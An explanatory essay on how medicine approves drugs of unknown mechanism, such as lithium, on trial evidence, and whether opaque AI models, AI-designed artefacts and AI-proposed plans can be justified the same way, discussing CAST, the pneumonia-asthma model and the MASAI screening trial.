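# Accepting solutions nobody understands because trials show they work: drugs of unknown mechanism and AI designs

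## How medicine approves drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Doctors prescribe lithium carbonate, a salt, for bipolar disorder, an illness in which patients swing between mania (little sleep, racing thoughts, reckless energy) and depression. They have done so for some seventy-five years, but nobody yet knows the drug's mechanism of action, the chain of causes by which a treatment produces its effect. Doctors trust it because of how patients fared in trials.

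Some people now argue that people can accept the products of artificial intelligence (AI) as they accepted lithium, by testing them and watching the results, even when an AI system proposes a molecule, a circuit or a policy that no human can follow. Lithium and an unexplained circuit would both be opaque solutions, which people can test and use although nobody can explain why they work. How far the comparison holds depends on what medicine checks, and what it leaves unchecked, before it approves a drug that nobody understands.

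### Lithium

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, began testing lithium because of a mistaken theory that a toxin in the urine of manic patients caused their illness. He injected urine into guinea pigs and tried lithium urate on them mainly because it dissolves well. The animals became lethargic, which Fountoulakis (2025), in *The Rise of a Legend*, thinks was probably early lithium poisoning. Cade conceded in his 1949 paper, which Schioldann quotes in *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*, that it "may seem a long distance from lethargy in guinea pigs" to psychotic patients. He took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten people with mania. All ten improved, and five went home after years in and out of hospital. Schioldann reports that patients with schizophrenia showed no fundamental improvement. Depressed patients did not change.

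Cade's evidence for lithium was that patients' symptoms came back when they stopped taking it. His first patient, W.B., relapsed about six weeks after stopping and recovered within two weeks of resuming. W.B. died in May 1950, and Cade recorded the cause as lithium poisoning. Cade stopped using the drug and, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025), forbade its use in his hospital. Cardiologists had meanwhile been recommending lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed.

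A blood test made lithium usable. Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, working in Melbourne, treated 100 patients and measured the lithium in their blood with a flame photometer, which identifies a metal by the light it gives off in a flame. They reduced or stopped the dose when signs of poisoning appeared. Nobody died, and all but one of the thirty-odd manic patients improved. The average blood level was about 1.0 milliequivalents per litre (for lithium, the same as millimoles per litre). Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, give today's therapeutic range as 0.5 to 1.0. The label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries a boxed warning that toxicity "can occur at doses close to therapeutic concentrations" and that doctors should have prompt blood testing available before they start treatment.

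That procedure depends on poisoning becoming more likely as the blood level rises, not on a theory of mood. Even this pattern was rough. The Danish physician Mogens Schou found no strong correlation between blood level and signs of toxicity in his patients, and psychiatrists did not settle the recommended levels until 1976.

Schou published the first controlled study of lithium in mania in 1954. He tossed a coin to decide who got lithium and who got a placebo, and swapped the two every fortnight. *Psychotropic Medication of Acute Episodes of Mood Disorders* describes it as the first placebo-controlled double-blind trial in psychopharmacology, but Fountoulakis notes that only some of the patients were properly randomized. Approval came slowly, partly because nobody could patent an element, so companies had little reason to apply. France approved lithium in 1961, Britain in 1966 and Germany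 in 1967. The FDA approved it for manic episodes in April 1970, when 49 countries had already done so, and extended the approval to prevention in 1974.

Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms for lithium and have studied three of them most. One concerns cyclic AMP, a molecule that relays signals inside cells. In the 1980s, Belmaker's laboratory showed that ordinary doses of lithium blocked the cyclic AMP response to adrenaline in patients. He argues that if lithium worked this way, chemists should by now have made useful drugs that act on the pathway more precisely, and they have not.

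The inositol theory lasted longer. Lithium blocks an enzyme that nerve cells need to recycle inositol, a small molecule they use in signalling, at around 0.8 millimolar, a concentration well within the range found in treated patients. If the theory is right, another compound that blocks the same enzyme should act like lithium. Ebselen blocks it and lowers inositol in the brain, but Belmaker's laboratory reported in 2020 that it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests.

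The remaining candidate is GSK-3, an enzyme that acts on over a hundred other proteins. Lithium inhibits it directly, but at about 2.1 millimolar, roughly twice the highest concentration doctors aim for. Belmaker also objects that two decades of work have produced no GSK-3 drug for bipolar disorder. This seems the weaker of his points, because nobody has made a GSK-3 inhibitor that reaches the brain selectively enough to try in patients. The theory therefore hasn't been tested in the way that the inositol theory was tested with ebselen.

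Sakrajda and Rybakowski read the literature more hopefully and see many lines of evidence pointing to GSK-3 and the inositol pathway. Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* lists GSK-3 inhibition among lithium's key mechanisms, *Lithium as a Potential Senostatic Agent in Central Nervous System Aging* places both candidates within a broader network of effects, and *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* still describes the mechanisms behind mood regulation as something researchers need to work out. Lithium's biochemical effects are mostly not in doubt, but nobody has shown which of them, if any, stops a manic episode. As a result, Belmaker points out, no laboratory test predicts who will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better lithium.

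### How a trial separates cause from coincidence

By early 1959 Schou had found 15 published reports on lithium in mania, covering 370 patients, of whom 304 (82%) had improved. He was right to treat the figure with caution, because manic episodes eventually end by themselves. The reports also differed in how they defined mania and improvement, and in how long doctors observed the patients. Apart from Schou's own, none had a comparison group, so nobody knew how many of the 370 would have improved without treatment.

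A randomised controlled trial assigns treatment by chance. Suppose each patient has two possible outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the drug and $Y(0)$ without it. Investigators see only one of the two, so they cannot measure the drug's effect on any single person. They can estimate the average effect, $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, if the treated and untreated groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody has thought of, so the difference between their average results is an estimate of the drug's average effect.

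Chance can still deal one group the healthier patients, but the size of that error is calculable, and it shrinks as the groups grow. The proportions in BALANCE, a trial that compared lithium with the epilepsy drug valproate, serve for an illustration: 41% of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes against 31% on valproate. With 100 people in each group, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. With 400 in each it would do so about one time in 300. (Belmaker calls the actual BALANCE result barely significant, and too small to matter much beside the side effects.)

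The dispute over whether lithium prevents relapse was about how the drug had been tested. In 1967 Schou and his colleague Poul Baastrup compared patients with their own past. The patients had relapsed every 8 months on average before lithium and every 60 to 85 months on it, and their time in mania fell from 13 weeks a year to under two. Even differences this large could mislead, because patients tend to enter a study when their illness is at its worst, and a bad stretch is often followed by a better one whatever the patient takes. Two psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London, Aubrey Lewis and Michael Shepherd, dismissed the preventive effect as a myth. Fountoulakis, who has no doubt that lithium works, concedes that they were probably right about the method at the time.

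Baastrup and Schou answered with a trial published in *The Lancet* in August 1970. Patients already on lithium either stayed on it or were switched to a placebo without knowing it, so their histories could no longer explain a difference between the groups. But stopping a drug abruptly might itself cause a relapse, and this design makes it hard to distinguish such a relapse from one caused by losing the drug's protection.

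The 1970 trial was also double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who was taking which pill. Blinding matters most when the outcome is a judgement, and judging how manic someone seems is very subjective. Schou's critics suggested that he was biased because his brother had recovered on lithium after decades of depression. The suggestion was unkind, but a rater with that experience could be biased, which is a good reason to hide the allocation. Blinding is seldom perfect, though. Some of Schou's long-term patients told him that they felt "kept down" by lithium, and patients who notice that effect can guess which pill they are taking.

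The last element is the endpoint, the outcome the trial is designed to measure, such as relapse within a year. Investigators choose it in advance because a trial records many outcomes, and anyone choosing among them afterwards will usually find one that improved. The endpoint also limits which uses the trial can support. A trial that measures manic symptoms over a few weeks supports approval for treating mania, but preventing it requires a separate trial, which is why the FDA's two approvals of lithium came four years apart.

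Running a trial does not require a view about how the drug works. An investigator who thought lithium dissolved a toxin and another who thought it calmed overactive neurons could run the same trial and would have to accept the same result.

### What each phase tests

Before testing a compound in people, a drug company needs animal and laboratory data good enough for the FDA to allow it. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that Cade would probably not meet that requirement today, and counts the loss of drugs in this way as a drawback of the rules.

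FDA regulations then divide human testing into phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and investigators use it to learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients who have the disease and provides the first substantial evidence of whether the drug works, at what dose, and with which common short-term harms. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand patients, usually in randomised trials against a placebo or an existing treatment, and supplies most of the evidence the FDA uses to weigh benefit against risk. Investigators may study the drug's mechanism along the way, and the regulations say phase 1 can include such work, but a company can proceed to phase 2 without knowing the mechanism.

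The number of patients in a trial limits which harms it can detect. If a drug causes a serious harm in a fraction $r$ of the people who take it, the probability of seeing at least one case among $n$ treated patients is $1-(1-r)^n$. A programme that treats 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, but only about a 26% chance for one that affects one in 10,000. The detection rate, the probability that a trial would reveal a flaw if there were one, is at most this high, because someone still has to recognise that the drug caused a single case of liver failure. A one-year trial cannot detect harms that take ten years to develop, however many people are in it.

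Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug's safety after it goes on sale, which is called post-marketing surveillance. Doctors and patients report suspected harms to the FDA, companies must pass on serious and unexpected ones within 15 days, and since 2007 the agency has been able to order manufacturers to do further safety studies. This monitoring has no fixed end because concerns can grow even decades after a drug comes into use. Psychiatrists have used lithium since the middle of the last century, and Belmaker notes growing concern about the effects of long-term treatment on the kidneys and parathyroid glands.

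### What American law asks for

In 1962 Congress began requiring drugs to be proven effective as well as safe. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. The Act defines this as "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as labelled. According to Belmaker, this usually means that the drug outperformed a placebo in at least two large trials. Since 1997 the Act has also allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence.

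The Act's other grounds for refusing approval include inadequate safety tests, results that show the drug is unsafe, poor manufacturing controls and misleading labelling, but not ignorance of how the drug works.

The FDA's regulations define "adequate and well-controlled" entirely in terms of ruling out other explanations for the result. The purpose of a clinical investigation is "to distinguish the effect of a drug from other influences", such as spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Investigators must have a valid comparison group, assign patients in a way that minimises bias (ordinarily at random), take steps such as blinding to limit bias in the assessment, and use reliable measures of the outcome. Uncontrolled studies "are not acceptable as the sole basis for the approval of claims of effectiveness". Under this rule, neither Cade's ten patients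 nor all but one of the 15 reports that Schou collected in 1959 could have been the sole basis for approval.

Regulators can accept a comparison with past patients when the disease is predictably fatal or the drug's effect is obvious, as with a general anaesthetic, even if nobody understands how the drug works. A separate rule allows drugs against toxic substances to be approved on animal evidence when a trial in people would be unethical, but only if scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents or reduces it.

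The labelling rules, which apply to ordinary drugs too, also cover mechanism. A drug's label must have a subsection summarising what scientists have established about the mechanism in humans, and where they have established nothing it must contain "a statement about the lack of information". Companies may sell the drug with this statement on its label. For example, the FDA-approved label for Lithobid, a slow-release lithium tablet, includes the statement that the "specific biochemical mechanism of lithium action in mania is unknown". A newer lithium label, reproduced in the database DrugCentral, has much the same sentence.

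### How common such drugs are

Other approved drugs besides lithium have unknown mechanisms, though how many depends on what one counts. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, started from existing estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on) and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict targets for the 7% from the drugs' chemical structure, then searched the literature and found that other scientists had already reported most of the predicted targets. This left only 13 FDA-approved drugs without a known target and cut the worldwide number from 352 to 44. For seven drugs whose targets were still unknown, including the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, they predicted a target and confirmed it by experiment.

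The correction was large, so anyone who cites the 7% should also cite the 13. But it applies only to targets. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues did not reduce the 18%, and a drug can have a known target but an unknown mechanism. Biochemists can name several enzymes that lithium inhibits, for example, but they don't know which of them matters.

A stricter definition of a drug target raises the number of drugs without a known one. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) counted a target only if there was evidence that it produced the therapeutic effect, and assigned none where the literature was inconclusive. It listed targets for 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving 91, or about one in twenty, without one. Its example of a hard case was dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug that the FDA approved in 2009 with a label giving its mechanism as "unknown". One database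 listed a single potassium channel as the drug's target, and another listed 18 proteins but marked the role of each as uncertain. None of the databases checked included the channel that recent experiments had pointed to. "Unknown" is a standard entry in ChEMBL's mechanism field, according to *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (2025).

Drug discovery has also relied on observed effects more than textbooks might suggest. Between 1999 and 2008, the FDA approved 50 small-molecule drugs that were the first to work in their particular way. Researchers found 28 of them by phenotypic screening, which means testing compounds on cells or animals and keeping those that have the desired effect. They found only 17 by choosing a target first and looking for a compound that acts on it, although most of the industry favored that approach at the time. Scientists later worked out a molecular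 mechanism for the 28 drugs, but they still haven't explained how lithium works.

### Models, artefacts and plans

Several features of pills make this testing possible. A factory can make millions of identical tablets, and thousands of people share a diagnosis, so researchers can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. A doctor can start with a small dose and stop if it goes badly, and the results are visible within weeks or at worst a few years. Opaque AI outputs have these features to different degrees, though people tend to group them together as "AI solutions."

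An AI model in repeated use, such as a program that reads X-rays or recommends doses, follows an opaque procedure. Because it handles many cases, investigators can randomly assign patients to be treated with or without its help and compare the outcomes. A tablet stays the same over time, but the model gives a new answer to each new case, and its developers may soon replace it with a new version.

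When an AI designs an object such as a molecule, an antenna or a chip, the puzzle is why the design works. Once built, it is an ordinary object, and engineers can make copies and test some until they break. An AI-designed drug goes through the same trial phases as any other drug, and the FDA does not need to consider who or what designed it.

A plan that people will carry out only once can't be tested the way a drug is. Suppose an AI system that proposes plans for people to accept or reject recommends a complete redesign of a country's electricity market, for reasons no economist can follow. Investigators would have no control group, the first attempt would be the full redesign, and people may disagree for twenty years about whether it worked. Because the system is used repeatedly, investigators could test it on many smaller problems and record how well its plans work. That would give them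 evidence about the system, but they would still need some reason to think that its record on small problems carries over to this one.

Lithium became an accepted treatment because doctors tested it on many patients against a comparison group, could adjust the dose, and monitored its effects for decades afterwards. Which of the three, the AI model, the artefact or the plan, is enough like a drug for a trial to justify its use in the same way?

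## The case for relying on trials instead of explanation

Of the three, the AI model in repeated use is the most like a drug, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for judging it as one. He was answering an old demand that programs advising doctors be able to justify their advice. The computer scientist William Swartout made this demand in 1983, on the grounds that a doctor can ask a human expert for reasons. Many of today's most accurate programs cannot give them. They are deep-learning systems with no theory of disease built into them. Their designers supply labelled examples, such as photographs of retinas with and without diabetic damage, and software adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs match the labels. The designers can describe the training, but often can't say why the trained model gave a particular patient a particular answer.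 Some commentators concluded that medicine should prefer simpler models, even less accurate ones.

London thinks this gets medicine wrong. He argues that doctors' theories about diseases and drugs are often false or incomplete, and that the results of rigorous tests are often better founded than the theories offered to explain them. If a tested opaque system makes fewer mistakes than a simpler one, choosing the simpler one means more missed diagnoses and needless procedures, and some patients will die as a result. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets the errors.

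### Doctors and bridge-builders

London accepts that people should expect an explanation in some fields, such as structural engineering. Engineers know which properties of a site and a material matter to a bridge, and they can calculate how a design will behave under load to within a useful margin of error. They can therefore give good grounds for trusting a bridge before anyone drives across it, and tell a town council which features it can change to save money. Their explanations support reliability because they know almost all the relevant causes.

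Medical knowledge is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. London borrows an example from Aristotle, in which someone who knows from experience that chicken is good for patients can help them, while someone who knows the theory that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean cannot.

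The record of drug development supports relying on trials over explanation. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach phase 3 fail there. Most of these drugs had a plausible mechanism, and the ones that reached phase 3 also had encouraging results in patients. Theory presumably helps companies do better than choosing compounds at random, but a theory good enough to pick candidates can still be a poor reason to give one of them to patients.

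London adds that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trials, so a doctor has to guess how far a result applies to them. The doctor relies on associations built up over years that other people can't inspect, and an equally qualified colleague may reach a different conclusion. In an earlier paper, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London complained that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at such judgements and undervalue statistical methods. Investigators can at least run a computer model on thousands of past cases and count its errors.

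### Four treatments with good explanations

The argument draws much of its force from treatments that doctors adopted because the reasoning behind them seemed sound.

In 1894 the American surgeon William Halsted developed the radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and all the lymph nodes under the arm. Doctors widely believed that breast cancer was a local disease that spread outwards in a predictable way, so a big enough operation should cure it. According to OncLive, a cancer news site, nobody had reproducible data to support the theory or to show that the operation worked, and for almost a hundred years surgeons disagreed only about whether it was radical enough.

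Bernard Fisher, another American surgeon, began a randomised trial in 1971 that enrolled 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer. Some had the radical operation, some had only the breast removed and then had radiation, and the rest had only the breast removed, with surgeons taking out the nodes later if cancer appeared there. Over 25 years of follow-up, survival did not differ significantly between the radical operation and the lesser ones (Santiago, 2002, *Twenty-Year Follow-up of a Randomized Trial Comparing Total Mastectomy, Lumpectomy, and Lumpectomy*). According to Cancer Network, a second trial showed in 1985 that removing just the tumour and giving radiation worked as well as removing the whole breast.

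The reasoning behind high-dose chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer was also plausible. Higher doses kill more cancer cells, but they also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors could get round this by removing some of the patient's marrow, giving her a dose she would not otherwise survive, and then putting the marrow back. Many women had this treatment before anyone had properly compared it with ordinary chemotherapy. When researchers did, they found that women given the high-dose treatment lived no longer, even though it was far harsher.

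Researchers thought beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, might protect cells from the damage that leads to cancer because it is an antioxidant. Studies of people's diets and blood supported this idea. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* reports that nine major studies comparing people with and without lung cancer had all found less cancer among those who ate more carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene. Seven more had found the same for people with higher levels in their blood, even after researchers allowed for smoking.

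The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) tested the idea on 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. Half took 30 milligrams of beta-carotene and a large dose of vitamin A every day, and the others took a placebo. *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* reports 388 new lung cancers. The investigators stopped the treatment 21 months early because the people taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths. A separate trial of beta-carotene in about 29,000 people found 16% more lung cancers. The harm seems to be confined to smokers and asbestos workers. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* reports that among 22,071 American male doctors, only 11% of whom smoked, those on beta-carotene had no more lung cancer than the rest.

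The earlier studies may have measured everything correctly. People with more beta-carotene in their blood did get less lung cancer, perhaps because they ate more fruit and vegetables, which contain many other substances. Beta-carotene levels predicted lung cancer risk well, but raising them with pills did not reduce that risk. An AI model trained on patient records learns the same kind of association, so a model that predicts well may still be a bad guide to what doctors should change.

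### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The fourth case is the most instructive because the drugs did what the theory required. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and the extra beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they prevented deaths.

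The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. Investigators first gave each patient one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) openly and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only those who responded went on to the randomised, double-blind stage, where they received either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. In April 1989 the investigators withdrew encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The final count, after an average of ten months, was:

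| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the difference, because patients who have had a heart attack often die of heart disease anyway, and the two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems such as fainting and new heart attacks. The moricizine part of the trial continued until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it early too because of excess deaths, according to the trial record on Veeva, a database of clinical trials.

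In their final report, the investigators wrote that they didn't know how encainide and flecainide had caused the extra deaths. Flecainide's label now carries a boxed warning for patients who have had a heart attack, so regulators acted on the harm without knowing its mechanism, as they had with lithium's benefit.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence from trials over reasoning about mechanisms. The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes this reading. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021) summarises his account, in which cardiologists had never agreed on the theory. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the link between extra beats and sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference to decide what the companies' trials should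 measure. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who ran it, had industry support and cut off critical discussion. The conference chose suppression of extra beats as an acceptable endpoint because it was cheaper to measure than deaths, and the FDA agreed, although several of its staff doubted that it was enough.

If Holman is right, CAST shows less about mechanisms and more about endpoints than Howick thinks. The trials that companies ran before approval correctly showed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but could not show whether patients lived longer. Anyone who wants to accept an opaque AI system because of a trial has to ask which outcome the trial measured.

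Trials can also show that a treatment works when a mistaken theory suggests it won't. Doctors now use beta-blockers widely in heart failure because of trial results that *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes as unexpected. The drugs slow the heart and weaken its contractions, which would seem to make heart failure worse.

All these cases support London's argument, but people who argue for trials collect cases where theory failed, and nobody keeps a similar list of the times when a plausible mechanism led to the right treatment. The four treatments also went wrong because doctors adopted them before anyone had tested their effect on the outcome that mattered, and an unexplained treatment adopted as hastily could have done as much harm. The cases are therefore strong evidence that an explanation can't replace a trial, but weaker evidence that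 a trial makes an explanation unnecessary.

### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

The example that critics of opaque models cite most often is a project from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks, the ancestors of today's deep-learning systems, were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds the weights up. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

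The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

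The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma data, but they couldn't know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was safe. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one number.

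Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a model that computes a patient's probability of death $p$ as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and $f_j$ is a curve that gives the risk that fact adds or takes away. The second sum covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. Doctors can look at every curve separately, and can redraw or delete one that looks dangerous. The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and nobody on the original project had noticed either of these. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such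 As Health Care* Caruana says he believes that the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern as well.

Critics of opaque models conclude that accuracy tests can't catch this kind of mistake. If investigators test the model on new patients from the same hospitals, the dangerous pattern improves its score, because asthmatic patients there really do die less often. Caruana (2022) makes this point in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* and says that anyone using a model they can't read is "flying blind".

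London replies that the model was not wrong. It answered a different question. It estimated

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{usual care})$$

the chance that a patient with features $x$ dies when doctors treat that patient as they normally do. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{sent home})$$

and for asthmatic patients the two are far apart. The first quantity has uses of its own, such as finding groups of patients who still die too often under normal care. But the data could not supply the second, because hospitals had seldom sent asthmatic patients home. London adds that the asthma pattern is only the most visible case, since every patient's outcome in the data partly reflects treatment that the data did not record. He concludes that investigators should test a model on the exact decision that people will use it for, and that being able to read it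 may even do harm, by tempting doctors to treat its associations as causes.

Caruana agrees that these are different questions. In a 2022 talk, he described the original model as correct for actuarial uses, such as setting insurance premiums, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The remaining disagreement is over how to discover that a model is being used for the wrong question. In the 1990s somebody read a rule and saw that it was absurd. Under London's approach, the final safeguard is a prospective trial, in which investigators let the model help decide who goes home and then count the deaths. Such a trial might detect the problem, but only after some asthmatic patients had died.

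A trial might also miss the danger to asthmatic patients. Suppose one patient in twenty had asthma, and sending them home raised their chance of dying from 10% to 20%. The overall death rate would rise by only half a percentage point, and a model that made better decisions about the other nineteen could more than make up for it. The trial would then show an overall improvement, and the investigators could miss the extra deaths unless they had planned to analyze asthmatic patients separately. Reading the model is an easy check to make before the trial, somewhat like the animal tests that come before phase 1. London could accept such a check, since he objects only to making it a general requirement.

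Insisting on a readable model does not always mean accepting lower accuracy. London describes Caruana and colleagues as preferring less accurate models, which is true of their decision in the 1990s but not really of their 2015 paper. There the readable model scored 0.857, better than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). Caruana and colleagues did not retrain a neural network, but the old ones had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset. Caruana now says that accuracy and readability no longer trade off for tabular data. If so, London's charge of "lethal prejudice" applies to fewer models than he suggested, because hospitals often have a readable model that is just as good. The charge applies best to images, where the inputs are millions of pixels rather than 46 named facts. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard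 (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reject it altogether, and the next section covers the arguments against relying on trials.

### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

In 2022, Liam McCoy and colleagues reached a conclusion close to London's, starting from evidence-based medicine, the movement that taught doctors to rank randomised trials above reasoning from mechanisms. They compare the demand for explainable AI to the older habit of trusting a treatment because its mechanism made sense. They point out that many well-tested treatments are inexplicable, and so is much clinical judgement. They think explanations are worth having when they improve a system's performance or people's trust in it, but have no value in themselves. They want researchers to work harder on ways to test systems that nobody can explain.

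The comparison is useful but not exact, because a medical mechanism is a claim about the patient's body, while an explanation of an AI model is a claim about the model. Halsted's mechanism was false, but the explanation in the pneumonia case was true, since the rule-based system did treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The researchers could see the danger without a correct theory of pneumonia, because they knew what the system was doing and how hospitals treat people with asthma. So the history of mistaken medical theories, though strong evidence against relying on mechanisms in medicine, doesn't count directly against examining how a model works.

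The case against relying on explanations is stronger when a second program produces them. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a distinction that Boris Babic and colleagues draw between a model simple enough to read and an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards. In the second case, the software fits a simpler function that roughly reproduces the opaque model's answers, but the opaque model still makes the decisions. The simpler function may therefore give a plausible reason that had little to do with the answer. London makes a similar point about people, who can usually rationalise a decision afterwards in several ways, none of which need be the real reason.

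### Reliability as a ground for trust

London's argument doesn't explain why a good record should justify believing a particular answer that nobody can check. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered an explanation in 2021, which they call computational reliabilism. It builds on reliabilism, an older philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result, even if nobody can follow its steps.

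A doctor needs some evidence that the algorithm is reliable. In earlier work with Nico Formanek, Durán listed several kinds, only some of which a trial supplies. Developers can check that the program does what they designed it to do and that its results match measurements. They can vary the inputs and assumptions to see whether the results hold up. Users can look at how similar programs have succeeded or failed, and experts can judge whether the approach is sound.

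Durán and Jongsma think that a reliable algorithm's result justifies a belief, such as that a patient probably has a tumour, but that doctors must also judge what is good for the patient when deciding what to do about it. An elderly patient, for example, may reasonably refuse surgery even when everyone agrees that the tumour is there.

The weak point of the view is the word "process". Suppose a program has read 100,000 scans correctly, and then the developer updates it, or a hospital buys a different scanner. Whether the old record still supports the program's next answer depends on whether this counts as the same process, and we can't tell that from the record alone. London's conditions are largely an attempt to address this problem in practice.

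### London's conditions

London asks regulators to treat an AI system somewhat like a drug, which they approve for specific uses. They would specify the task for which investigators have shown the system to be accurate, and discourage other likely uses. This rule alone would have kept the pneumonia model out of admission decisions, because investigators had shown only that it could predict deaths under normal care. Doctors should be just as careful not to overextend bad results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) criticizes them for applying CAST's finding, which came from patients with a recent heart attack, to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

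Before anyone uses the system on patients, London wants developers to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and to look for the conditions under which it fails. Investigators should then run prospective trials that compare it with standard care, using endpoints that matter to patients. If doctors already do the same task, the trial should measure their accuracy too, because comparing the system with doctors is fairer than comparing it with perfection. Hospitals should keep auditing the system after it enters use, because patients and treatments change.

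London thinks relying on trials protects patients from arbitrary power as well as from error. Explanations are valuable partly because they let people challenge an expert's decision. London would instead require a public record of what the system is for and how well it does that job, so that a hospital can't quietly use it for something else.

The conditions are demanding, so he defends valuing results over reasons only for systems that diagnose or predict in large numbers of similar cases, where investigators can later learn the right answer. He warns against expecting such systems to show which intervention would help, unless someone tests that too. A plan that a country will carry out only once can't meet his conditions, and a trial can miss rare or delayed harms even from a model that meets them all.

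### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden comes close to what London asked for. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and experienced radiologists are scarce. In the trial, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it, according to Lund University. The radiologists did not need to know how the software arrived at a score.

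Between April 2021 and December 2022 the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In early results, the AI group needed 44% less screen reading and had 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Neither figure shows whether the women were better off. Some small tumours never cause illness, and software that flagged more of these would also increase the number of cancers detected.

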